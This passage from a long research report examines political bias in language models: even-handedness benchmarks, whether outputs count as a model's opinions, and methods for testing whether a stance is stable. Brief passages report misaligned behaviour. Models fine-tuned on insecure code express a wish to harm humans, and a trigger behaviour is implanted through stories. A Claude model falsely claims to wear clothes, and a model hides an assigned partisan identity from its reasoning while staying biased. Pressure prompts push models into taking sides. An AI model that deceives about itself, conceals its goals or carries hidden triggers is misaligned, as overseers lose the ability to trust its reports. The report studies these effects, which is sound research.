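The strictness of the test matters even more. Phan and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 90% on Anthropic's test but 39.3% for sentiment consistency on their own. The judge in their test checks for 38 specific techniques, such as hedging one side's claims more than the other's. Both figures are correct, but "90% even-handed" means little without the name of the test. Both companies also concentrated on American politics, so these scores wouldn't reveal leans like those WorldPOLL found on Russian politicians' posts.

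### Refusals and false balance

A model can easily be even-handed by refusing both of two opposed requests, so these tests count refusals separately. Llama 3.1 8B was most even-handed before Harris and colleagues fine-tuned it, when it also refused most often. Refusing both requests is defensible when both are for something harmful, such as a forged letter from Frump or from his rival, but not when they are ordinary political questions. Anthropic's test accepts a refusal of both sides in the harmful cases.

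Paired tests can also count an accurate difference as bias. Phan and colleagues pair The Guardian with The Daily Mail, empathy with logic, and Whole Foods with Cracker Barrel. These pairings are judgment calls, and a model that describes one member of a pair less favourably than the other may lose points. If Frump has a fraud conviction and his rival has a clean record, accurate answers about how bad they are should differ.

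Phan and colleagues address this by including false balance, meaning equal weight for a consensus view and a fringe one, among the 38 techniques their judge model checks for. They say their training leaves consensus positions alone and affects only issues disputed between left and right. That aim is sensible, but it relies on the judge to classify the difference between each pair of answers as a matter of fact or of slant. The judge learned what is contested from its own training. If it wrongly classifies Frump's conviction as a partisan talking point, it will reward the model for playing the conviction down.

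## Whether an output is the model's own view

Training and prompting can make a dialogue agent's answers about Boris Frump milder, but a milder answer doesn't necessarily express a milder opinion. Shanahan claims that neither the raw model's insult nor the tuned model's "a well-known politician" is the model's opinion. Whether he is right depends on what an opinion is and what a speaker has to do to express one.

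### Asserting, reporting and performing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting as the act of claiming that something is the case. A belief is a state rather than an act, so a person can believe for years that Frump is a crook without ever telling anyone. An opinion is a belief about something that reasonable people disagree about, such as whether he is a good politician. To state a view, a speaker has to hold it and sincerely assert it.

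People can do quite different things with nearly the same words.

| Who speaks | What they say | What they are doing | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A critic at a rally | "Frump is a national disgrace" | Sincerely asserting an opinion | Believing it and putting it forward as true |
| A rival's press secretary who secretly likes Frump | "Frump is a national disgrace" | Asserting insincerely | Putting it forward as true |
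| A newsreader | "His critics call Frump a national disgrace" | Reporting | Putting forward as true that the critics say it |
| An actor playing a critic | "Frump is a national disgrace" | Performing | Saying the line |

On some early accounts, asserting something requires believing it. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think this is probably too strong, because people can assert things they don't believe. But they find it plausible that an asserter must at least be able to believe or disbelieve what they say.

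The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that some sentences can be true even though nobody can sensibly assert them, such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assertion and Belief* that a person who asserts something presents themselves as believing it or having grounds for it, and here the speaker takes that back in the second half of the sentence. A pupil who reads "Frump is a national disgrace" off a worksheet and adds "but I don't believe that" makes sense, because reading a line aloud is a performance and doesn't show what the reader believes.

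### Shanahan's argument

The passage about Frump is brief, and Shanahan gives most of the reasons for it elsewhere in *Talking About Large Language Models*. Put together, they make roughly this argument:

1. A base model is a model of text, and sampling from it produces a likely continuation.
2. A continuation sampled from a model of many writers' text is nobody's assertion.
3. Preference training changes which continuations are likely, but does not turn the model into a different kind of thing.
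4. So the tuned model's continuation is not its opinion either.

To support this, he compares a man called Bob with BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model. Alice asks both which country is south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Unlike BOT, Bob understands that a person has asked him, has some idea of what she already knows, means to tell her something, and could look at a map or ask a friend.

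Shanahan says the model inside BOT doesn't really know anything about Burundi. It might "know" that the word "Burundi" tends to follow certain other words, but he calls it a "profound category mistake" to confuse this with knowing where Burundi is. Similarly, the word "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" isn't a claim, so nobody can know it to be true.

He distinguishes this bare model from the whole system, which also includes the software that samples from the model and takes turns with the user, and perhaps other tools. He says the idea of the whole system having beliefs at least makes sense, although he thinks a system as simple as BOT still has none. People talk to systems, not bare models, so an argument about the bare model can't settle whether a dialogue agent has an opinion of Frump.

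The neutral answer is also a poor test of whether an output is the model's own view. "Boris Frump is a well-known politician" wouldn't be an opinion even if a person said it. In a harder case, 60% of the raters admired Frump, and the model, under strong training pressure, praised him 98% of the time. Calling him "a national treasure" does express an opinion, so we can ask whether anything or anyone holds it.

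### Does predicting text rule out believing?

A base model predicts text, but it may do other things by predicting text. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) point out that a determined reductionist could deny that a language model even predicts words, since it only crunches numbers. Hardly anyone does, because developers adjusted the number crunching until it predicted words well. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that we have a similar reason not to stop at word prediction. If one system can answer questions about baseball and another can give baking advice, next-word prediction doesn't explain why only one can name pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s, because both systems do it.

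Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) reply to Shanahan in *Large Language Models*. They accept that models learn by predicting words, but say that this leads models to represent grammar and relations between concepts without being explicitly trained to. They worry that "underclaiming" could discourage people from studying how the models work.

There is good evidence for such representations. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* discusses a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. A second program could work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Williams and Bayne describe a study in which Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activity in two Llama models that tracked whether a statement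 was true. When the researchers shifted this activity, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false.

The Llama result is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's claim that a bare model's mechanisms cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth. He could reply that the models track only what their training text presents as true. That may be so, but most people also know about Burundi only from what others have told them.

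This evidence is less useful for opinions. Researchers can compare a model's internal signals with a map of Africa, but they have no similar reference for whether Frump is a disgrace.

Shanahan has since said that he never meant prediction to exclude belief. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he says that he prefers asking how people use words to making claims about what things ultimately are. When he writes that language models do not literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for what a model says, even where it would be appropriate for a person who said the same thing. He also regrets having written that many intelligent tasks can be "reduced to" predicting the next token, and would now write "cast as". *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) applies the same approach, which comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein,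 to consciousness.

The clarification answers the objection but weakens the conclusion. If the issue is which words are appropriate, then "that is not the model's opinion" is advice about how to talk, and that advice could change. Shanahan wrote in the original paper that these systems might change how people use "believes" and "thinks".

### Is a sample from many writers nobody's assertion?

Suppose someone copies every post about Frump onto slips of paper, puts them in a hat and draws one that reads "a national disgrace". Whoever wrote that post asserted it, but the person who drew the slip did not. A base model's output may not even have an original author, because the model composes new text.

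A sample from a base model is nobody's assertion because nobody puts it forward as true. This holds however many people wrote the training data. If a developer trained a model only on letters written by Frump's sister, its continuations would be good evidence of what she thinks of him, but she wouldn't have asserted any of them. It also doesn't matter that the model's words come from other people, since everyone learns words that way. Whether a dialogue agent's answer is an assertion therefore depends on whether the agent can put something forward as true.

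In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and that the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. They think that base models fail the first requirement, while models tuned for correctness may meet the first but fail the second. According to Williams and Bayne, sanctioning involves others keeping track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker being sensitive to this, and the loss of credibility being bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that has a complaints button and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to criticism, but it doesn't seem to assert the temperature, and losing its users' trust does it no harm. Similarly, raters who mark down a false statement about Frump change how the model will answer in future, but few people would say that they have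 harmed it.

Williams and Bayne take the more generous view that chatbots are "proto-asserters". They consider four objections to chatbot assertion: that chatbots don't understand their words, have no beliefs or intentions, can't keep track of what their listeners think, and don't stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion. In most cases, they argue, the evidence shows that chatbots partly have the ability in question. They compare chatbots with a toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks about their day. The toddler may not quite be asserting that they went to the zoo, but is on the way to being able to. Williams and Bayne think the same is true of chatbots, which can defend, explain and retract what they have said.

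Zheng and colleagues tested one of these abilities, the grasp of what assertion requires, by asking 12 models whether sentences of Moore's kind made sense. Most of the models could tell asserting from reading aloud. When the speaker was reading the first half of the sentence from a worksheet instead of asserting it, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning and 40 without. The same change of setting raised acceptance of an ordinary sentence by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without.

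The models were worse at connecting the rule with a speaker's state of mind. In one situation in the study, a person has good evidence for a claim but believes the opposite. Most of the models answered that this person would not say the Moorean sentence. But when Zheng and colleagues gave the same models the sentence and asked who might have said it, the models tended to include that person. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. This fits the idea of partial ability fairly well, although a system could know all the norms of assertion without ever asserting anything.

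Others avoid a yes-or-no answer. Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, argues that machine output satisfies different accounts of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why people's intuitions conflict. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks that talking to a chatbot is a kind of make-believe, and that its outputs are literally meaningless but meaningful within the fiction. Williams and Bayne object that, on this view, a chatbot differs from a calculator only in how well it keeps up the pretence.

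### Does preference training change what a model is?

Shanahan's argument seems weakest in its claim that preference training leaves the model the same kind of thing. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that things can acquire new functions. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner but became a toy when its maker started selling it as one and redesigned it with new colours and molds. Grzankowski and colleagues say WD-40 is still only a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its maker designed it to displace water and doesn't seem to have changed the formula since. Fine-tuning is like the redesign of Play-Doh, because developers optimise the model to answer questions and give advice.

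Shanahan concludes from the random generator that the finished model matters more than the process that made it. If he is right, the fact that a tuned model began as a predictor of text can't show that it is still only a predictor.

However, a model's new function need not be to give opinions. If raters reward "a well-known politician" because neither side objects to it, training gives the model the function of not annoying people. By Butlin and Viebahn's standard, an output with only that function wouldn't be an assertion. Actual training also rewards accuracy, so most answers probably have a mixture of functions, and answers about contested entities are probably more about not annoying people.

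Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model learns to simulate many people and fictional characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Models trained to answer simple coding requests with insecure code sometimes also express a wish to harm humans, presumably because a person who slips security holes into someone's code is more likely to be malicious. The training doesn't have this effect if the prompts ask for insecure code.

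*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when models were fine-tuned only on stories about human characters, the assistants picked up habits from the characters they resembled. When the helpful, friendly characters talked about crows in response to a trigger, the assistant did too.

If a model has one character with steady traits, that character could have an opinion of Frump. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as whatever characteristics persist across one speaker's documents, and says that a persona can change its manner but must have consistent values. It also warns that training might assemble an assistant from fragments of many speakers. Anthropic's *persona vectors* calls shaping a model's character "more of an art than a science" and notes that xAI's Grok chatbot for a time sometimes identified as "MechaHitler".

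Shanahan's main reply is the role-play account, which he developed with McDonell and Reynolds. They illustrate it with a game of 20 questions in which the agent has to think of an object. The agent gives answers that fit its earlier ones without ever picking an object, and when the player gives up, it names one that fits them all. If the player regenerates that last reply, the agent may name a different object. In the same way, they say, an agent keeps many possible characters open rather than committing to one, and there is no "true authentic voice" behind them. An agent that has been hinting at a private opinion of Frump might "reveal" that it admires him, and then reveal contempt when the user regenerates the reply.

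The role-play account describes base models well, but Shanahan and colleagues focus on those models and admit that it is unclear how fine-tuning affects their account. They even say that the distinction between the simulator and the characters it simulates may start to break down. Their account therefore can't support the premise that preference training doesn't change what kind of thing a model is, because it leaves that question open.

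In both the role-play account and the persona selection model, beliefs belong to a character and not to the underlying model. Marks and colleagues list the role-play paper among their predecessors. Neither account shows that anyone actually holds the character's beliefs. Marks and colleagues quote a base model's completion of a story in which David gives a former colleague a lukewarm reference because he wants the job himself. We can discuss David's ambitions without thinking that anyone has them. If the Assistant is like David, its opinion of Frump is also an opinion within a story.

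But unlike David, a dialogue agent can answer readers' questions and send emails. Shanahan and colleagues accept that once role-play has real effects, the difference between really acting for oneself and playing someone who does starts to look "a little moot". They say this about actions, and it is less clear that it holds for opinions. Still, even a fictional opinion from the Assistant can have a real effect, such as changing how a user votes.

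### Systems that can check what they say

In his 2024 note, Shanahan explains belief in terms of finding things out. His example is a person who wonders whether a pot is full of water, goes to look, and then speaks or acts differently. Neither a bare model nor a simple chatbot can do anything like this. He describes a hierarchy of systems that runs from the bare model through the chatbot to systems that can take in images, retrieve web pages or run code, and finally to robots. He says the word "belief" needs less caution at each step.

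Many agents now search the web and run code, so by this test they are closer to having beliefs than BOT was. If a court convicts Frump on Tuesday, an agent with a search tool can find the ruling on Wednesday and withdraw an earlier statement that he had a clean record. The agent relies on other people's text for this, as most voters would.

Such an agent may even satisfy some norms of assertion without having beliefs. Zheng and colleagues contrast the norm that people should assert only what they believe with the norm that they should assert only what they have proper justification for. An agent that cites the ruling has something like a justification for saying that Frump is a convicted fraudster, whether or not it believes the claim.

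Opinions can respond to evidence too. A supporter who called Frump a national treasure on Monday might stop on Wednesday after reading the ruling. If an agent also switched from praise to criticism after reading it, it would be behaving as people with opinions do. But an agent trained for neutrality may well print "a well-known politician" on both days, because the training has removed the change in behaviour that would have been evidence of an opinion.

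Memory makes it less clear which entity would hold the opinion. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. On this view, "the model's opinion of Frump" may not refer to a single opinion. A conversation about the victims of the fraud could end in condemnation while another conversation with the same model ends in praise, and each opinion would belong to a different entity.

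### Beliefs as explanations of behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if ascribing them is a good way to explain and predict what it does. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that we never observe other people's beliefs either. We attribute them because it is much easier than describing the underlying mechanics, and attributing them to a language model could be reasonable for the same reason. Shanahan, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, accepts talk of a model's beliefs as a convenient shorthand, but wants people to remember how differently language models work from humans.

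A common objection to interpretationism, which DeVita makes in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, is that it ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems. Goldstein and Levinstein think convenience is not enough to justify ascribing beliefs. They consider the evidence that language models have internal representations strong, but think belief also requires stable dispositions to act. They ask whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. Chatbots' behaviour in games suggests that the outputs may be this stable, but Goldstein and Levinstein do not find the data decisive. Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief", which lets researchers discuss belief-like behaviour without first settling whether it involves real belief.

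On this approach, the most useful explanation of the neutral agent's output is that it avoids taking sides about politicians. This predicts that the agent will be equally bland about Frump's rival, while "It thinks Frump is a moderately good politician" would be a poor guide to what it will say next. An interpretationist should therefore ascribe to the agent an aim about how to talk rather than an opinion of Frump.

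The agent might have an opinion that shows up in its other outputs. After Phan and colleagues trained Qwen to write even-handedly, it still leaned left when it had to choose between policies. An interpretationist could count those choices as evidence of a view if they are stable.

### Whose view a neutral answer expresses

Raters rewarded the neutral answer, but it isn't their description of Frump. A rater who chooses "a well-known politician" over "a national disgrace" is judging which answer follows the instructions better, and may privately think him a disgrace. Often no rater will have seen the sentence, because a reward model extends their judgments to new text.

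The developer has a better claim, since it wrote the instructions. Philosophers discuss this as proxy assertion. In an example by Philip Nickel, which Williams and Bayne retell, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, and her request in the shop is really his. Some chatbots fit this pattern. If Frump's campaign runs a chatbot on its website and it calls him a national treasure, the campaign is making that claim, just as a police department is responsible for the fines its automated system issues.

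Williams and Bayne see no one who clearly fills the father's role for a general-purpose assistant. Nobody at the company has read the answer, and developers don't endorse everything their models write. OpenAI, for example, has described political biases in its models as bugs. A neutral answer does express the company's policy that its model should not take sides, but that policy is a view about chatbots rather than about Frump.

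Williams and Bayne raise a further difficulty with treating chatbots as proxies, which they take from Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy who reads out a script only passes on what someone else says. A proxy who can choose the words, such as a press secretary, makes their own claims about what their employer thinks, and so needs the same abilities as any other speaker. A chatbot composes its answers, so it seems more like the press secretary, and we still have to ask whether it can assert anything.

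*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that assigning responsibility to a chatbot's owners doesn't match how people deal with chatbots, because we can't make sense of the conversation without holding the chatbot itself responsible for what it says. That may be true of the conversation, but it doesn't much help a newspaper that wants a correction after an agent falsely says that Frump went to prison. The company can change what the agent tells everyone, whereas an apology from the agent reaches only one user.

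The bare model seems the worst candidate for holding a view. It assigns some probability to praise, insult and neutral description, and it doesn't print anything without the sampling software. The assistant character is a better candidate. If training has produced an assistant that reliably describes politicians without judging them, we can call the assistant discreet in the same sense that we call David ambitious. But this trait doesn't tell us what the assistant thinks of Frump.

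The remaining possibility, which Shanahan accepts, is that the opinion is nobody's. This seems right for a base model's continuation. It is also right for the opinion in a tuned agent's neutral answer, but that answer still contains the factual claim that Frump is well known, which a user can check and rely on. Shanahan's view is much harder to justify if a tuned agent regularly calls Frump a treasure, gives reasons and defends them.

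### "As an AI, I have no opinions"

An agent asked outright what it thinks of Frump may give this reply, but that doesn't settle the matter in Shanahan's favour, because developers often train agents to say such things. The essay *llms roleplay characters* notes that the Assistant is supposed to say that it is an AI, and perhaps also that it therefore has no feelings. When Shanahan and colleagues asked ChatGPT about its use of "I", it replied that the word was a linguistic convention and not a sign of self-awareness. They thought this answer sensible, and pointed out that OpenAI had fine-tuned the underlying model to reduce unwanted behaviour.

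A sentence is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose we start with a 30% chance that an agent has opinions. If training makes it deny having them 95% of the time whether it has them or not, a denial leaves the chance at 30%. If the training works slightly less well on agents that have opinions, so that they deny it 90% of the time while agents without opinions deny it 99% of the time, a denial lowers the chance only to 28%.

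Training can just as easily produce the opposite claim. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes a method for training models to take on a character, which was used for 11 characters. Researchers write a constitution for the character, train a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and then fine-tune it on synthetic text in which it reflects on itself. If one of the constitutions had called for strong opinions about politicians, the model would presumably have claimed to have them. Agents also make plainly false claims about themselves. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model running a vending business that told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

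If "opinions" means beliefs of any kind, no agent can sincerely say it has none, because it would have to believe what it said, and that belief would be an opinion. The statement makes sense if "opinions" covers only views on contested matters, but then it leaves open whether the agent has beliefs about everything else.

### "It's not my place to say"

Anthropic uses a trait to keep Claude's personal opinions out of political topics. In it, Claude is generally happy to offer opinions but says of these topics, "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion". When a judge or a civil servant says this, listeners assume that the speaker has an opinion and is withholding it. They may assume the same about Claude, but Anthropic wrote the sentence to describe how the model should behave, and the model would learn to say it whether or not it had an opinion to withhold.

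The persona selection model helps explain why neutral answers alone don't settle whether an output is the model's own view. A judge would call Frump, who is both loved and hated, "a well-known politician", but so would someone who has never thought about him, or an employee worried about bad publicity. Training on the neutral answer alone makes all of these characters more likely. Adding the sentence about it not being Claude's place favours the judge, so the Assistant may become a character with private opinions, even though the training doesn't specify them.

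When a novel's narrator refuses to say how they voted, there may be no answer to withhold, because the author may never have decided. Users can keep questioning an agent, though. If they tell it to drop the formalities, or to imagine that it has to choose, it will often answer, but it may not have been withholding that answer. In the 20 questions game, the agent names an object when the player gives up, although it never chose one. An agent under pressure could produce an opinion of Frump in the same way.

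Developers therefore have to choose between "I have no opinions" and "it's not my place" without knowing whether the agent has a view of Frump. If it does, "I have no opinions" is false and "it's not my place" is honest. If it doesn't, "I have no opinions" is true, at least about Frump, and "it's not my place" misleads people into thinking the agent is withholding a view.

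## How to test whether an output reflects a stable stance

If a dialogue agent outputs "Boris Frump is a national treasure", that is one sample from one prompt wording under one set of instructions. Another sample, a different wording or a new system prompt might have produced an insult. It makes sense to check whether the agent reliably praises him before asking whether the praise is its opinion.

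The simplest check is to sample the same prompt repeatedly, which soon rules out chance as the explanation for a consistent answer. Suppose one model praises Frump 95% of the time and another, like the base model in the example, does so 45% of the time. A single compliment is only 2.1 times as likely to come from the first model as from the second, but ten in a row are about 1,760 times as likely. Sampling should use an ordinary temperature, because greedy decoding would hide a near-even split. Some outputs vary even at temperature 0, which is why *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) had each model score every argument five times.

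### Rewording the question

Sampling one prompt a thousand times can't show whether its wording produced the answer. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of wording with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions that offers no neutral option. They changed only the opening question, asking for a model's "view" or its "thoughts" instead of its "opinion". Mistral 7B gave contradictory answers on 14 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its thoughts, but disagreed when asked for its view. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but their positions shifted by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

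Newer models are steadier, but their stances can still change with the wording of the prompt. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, on 24 issues, with three wordings of each. Every model changed sides on at least one issue, and Mistral 7B did so on 11.

They also reversed the questions, asking for example whether Russia was unjustified in attacking Ukraine instead of whether it was justified. This changed Mistral's stance on eight issues and GPT-4o's on none. Reversing a question helps detect a model's tendency to agree with whatever it is asked. If a model answers yes to both "Is Frump honest?" and "Is Frump dishonest?", neither answer is evidence of a stance on Frump.

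A paraphrase has to keep the meaning, which can be hard when the subject is contested. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants" as opposed political signals, not as synonyms. Similarly, "What do you make of the Frump circus?" is not a paraphrase of "What do you think of Frump?" because "circus" is disparaging.

Alali and colleagues also added short arguments. GPT-5 answered that demands for democracy drove the Arab Spring, but reversed its answer after a brief counterargument. Changing an answer in response to an argument can be reasonable, and people with settled opinions do it too. But if any short argument can change the answer, in either direction, that suggests the stance isn't stable. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, none of the methods the researchers tried changed the stance.

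### Swapping Frump for his rival

A model that praises every politician would pass all the tests so far. Testers can check whether the praise is specific to Frump by replacing his name with his rival's in the same sentence.

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, tested whether the names of 984 real politicians changed how a model labelled sentences. They used sentences whose wording determines the correct label. For example, if financial disclosures reveal that X kept undisclosed business ties, the label is "conflict of interest" whoever X is. They then measured, in standard deviations, how far each name moved the model's label probabilities from the average for that sentence. Centrist and left-of-centre politicians averaged 0.040 and right-of-centre ones −0.052. A few individuals were much further from zero, from Jacinda Ardern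 at 0.55 to Donald Trump at −0.87, so a tester would have to measure Trump himself and not infer his score from his party. The study covers only labelling tasks, and a model might treat the same names differently in an essay.

A swap also changes the wording, and models react to almost any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. It changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they switched the patient's gender, and 14.1% of the time when they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone. If swapping Frump for his rival changes 15% of answers, that means little without a comparison to a harmless edit of about the same length.

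Repeated sampling doesn't solve this problem. In another of their medical tests, 14 of 24 effects were larger than the variation between repeated draws, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. Counting changed answers can also miss a real effect. When the researchers changed men to women in short biographies, Qwen3-32B's odds of choosing "professor" over "nurse" fell by about 40%, yet its answers changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. Testers should compare the answer probabilities where they can see them.

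Testers can also attribute the same statement to different speakers. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an experiment in which a statement supporting Taiwan's independence got 85% agreement with no source and 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". If a model agrees that Frump saved the shipyards only when a shipyard worker says so, its answer depends on the source. That may be reasonable if the other source is less credible, such as Frump's press secretary.

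### Forced choices and open answers

Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier studies that gave language models the Political Compass Test, and 10 of them used prompts designed to force a choice. Without such a prompt, even the most compliant of the ten models they tested failed to pick an option about a quarter of the time, and four never picked one. In a sample of 100 of these non-answers, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides.

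Röttger and colleagues then put increasing pressure on the models to take a side, up to telling them that the questioner would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The older version of Mistral always complied, while GPT-4 rarely did. The researchers point out that if a model takes a side only under pressure, that side is poor evidence of a value it already had.

They also asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral for blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts, still telling them to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral on 23. Neither model ever shifted in the opposite direction, which suggests that either the earlier format encouraged agreement or the new ones encouraged disagreement.

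For Frump, a tester could ask "Is he a good politician, yes or no?", then ask for a blog post about him, then say "Tell me about Boris Frump." If the model answers yes, attacks him in the post and gives a balanced summary in response to the third prompt, no one output is the real stance that the others distort. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing the kinds of requests users are likely to make and making only local claims, such as "this model attacks Frump in blog posts".

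### A questionnaire and a ballot

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) found a similar split between two kinds of political question. In the first part of the study, 66 models answered the Swiss voting advice questionnaire Smartvote, and Barmettler compared 67 of their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. In the second, nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums from 2021 to 2026, given text from the official voter booklets in German, French, Italian and Romansh at three levels of detail. Gemini refused 98% of the brief German ballots, which left eight models for the main comparison.

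For each model, Barmettler correlated the parties' positions from left to right with how often the model agreed with them, so a negative correlation means more agreement with the left. The average was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums. The difference has a p-value of 0.008, the lowest the test can give with eight models, because all eight moved in the same direction. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict its referendum votes (correlation −0.25, p-value 0.55), although eight models are too few to rule out a link.

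The models may not have centrist views. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties more often recommend change, so a model that votes no on everything will seem to move away from them.

Memorisation is another possible explanation. GPT-5.4 matched the real result in 47 of the 48 votes, and most of those results were probably in its training data. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, but had few such votes to check. He also argues that memorisation couldn't explain the shift towards the centre, but it could explain some of the shift if centrist parties are usually on the winning side, because a model repeating memorised results would then usually match those parties' positions.

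Some models also voted differently in different languages. The third column below shows the agreement to expect if each model voted at random but kept the same share of yes votes.

| Model | Same vote in all four languages | Expected at random | Yes votes, lowest to highest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 13% | 46–48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 13% | 46–50% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83% | 12% | 45–52% |
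| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 61% | 6–17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81% | 14% | 54–60% |
| Command A | 77% | 12% | 40–54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 20% | 54–94% |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 9% | 17–82% |

Qwen and Grok are equally consistent, but Grok's consistency is much less impressive because it nearly always votes no. Mistral's 82% is for Romansh, in which it refused 42% of the ballots.

Alali and colleagues found that the language of a prompt can affect which side a model favours. In disputes between countries with different languages, 36.7% of stances reversed when the prompt switched from one country's language to the other's. In the dispute over the Aegean islands, GPT-4o-mini backed Greece when prompted in Greek and Türkiye when prompted in Turkish. If Frump is loved in one region and hated in another that speaks a different language, testing in only one of those languages would be a mistake.

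A tester might give a model a ballot on whether to rename the airport after Frump at a cost of two million. If the model calls Frump a treasure but votes no, the tester should try the same ballot with his rival's name before concluding that the model's stance on Frump has become negative.

### Changing the instructions

An agent may praise Frump because its system prompt tells it to. A tester should run the same questions with no system prompt, with an ordinary one, and with prompts that encourage praise or criticism. Testers can usually do this through a developer's API, but not on a company's own website, where users can't remove the hidden prompt.

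Reading a model's explanation is no substitute for testing its outputs. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to answer as a party supporter and hide that identity. The model never mentioned the identity in its reasoning, but its answers were still biased.

Prompts that push a model toward extreme positions also show how far its answers will move. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, gave 27 models eight extreme political personas and had them write short essays on the Political Compass propositions. They used another model's ratings of the essays to map the range of positions each model would express. The range covered 67.5% of the chart for Gemini 2.0 Flash but only 1.3% for DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-5 mini had nearly the same default position, well into the left-liberal quadrant, but Gemini 1.0 Pro's range covered 29%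 of the chart and GPT-5 mini's covered 62.5%.

An agent's default output about Frump is different from the range of outputs it gives under different personas. One agent might praise him by default but write a savage attack when told to play a critic, while another praises him whatever persona it gets. The second agent's praise is harder to change, but a narrow range doesn't have to mean conviction, because the model may refuse extreme personas or be bad at playing them.

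### Comparing the model with its earlier versions

Running the same prompt on the base model helps explain where a stance came from. If the base model praises and insults Frump equally often and the agent nearly always praises him, later training is the likely cause. If both praise him, the agent may have kept a tendency it learned from the corpus. Elbouanani and colleagues report that instruction tuning reduced the models' biases about names without changing their direction, which would fit the second case.

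Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared Llama 3.1 8B with its tuned version on sentence openings much like Shanahan's. The base model attacked Trump from the left, continuing "Donald Trump's presidency was" with "a disaster for the environment", and attacked Medicare for All from the right, saying it would be "a disaster for the American people". The tuned model described both neutrally. Inferring a political lean from these examples would also require repeated sampling.

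Comparing versions of a model can also show how easily unrelated training changes a stance. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one version of a model to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, using about 100 examples each. Terry's "base" model is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before the sports training. It was already instruction-tuned, so it isn't a base model in the sense used in this report.

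Terry had all three models rate their support for nine political subjects, such as gay marriage and immigration, from 0 to 9. The original gave more than 95% of its probability to a single number on eight of the nine questions. Both new versions spread their answers more widely and sometimes gave gay marriage a 1, while the original almost always gave it a 9. The new versions mostly resembled each other and had no clear lean, although Terry had expected the coastal one to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative.

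Terry then placed selected ratings in the conversation as the model's own and asked the model 50 times to explain each one. The original model almost always justified its number. The sports-trained versions sometimes contradicted theirs and also gave incoherent or irrelevant explanations, even for ordinary ratings. When gay marriage was rated 1, the southern version's different answers included a defense of the score, a claim that it "should have been a 9", and a claim that marriage equality is a basic human right.

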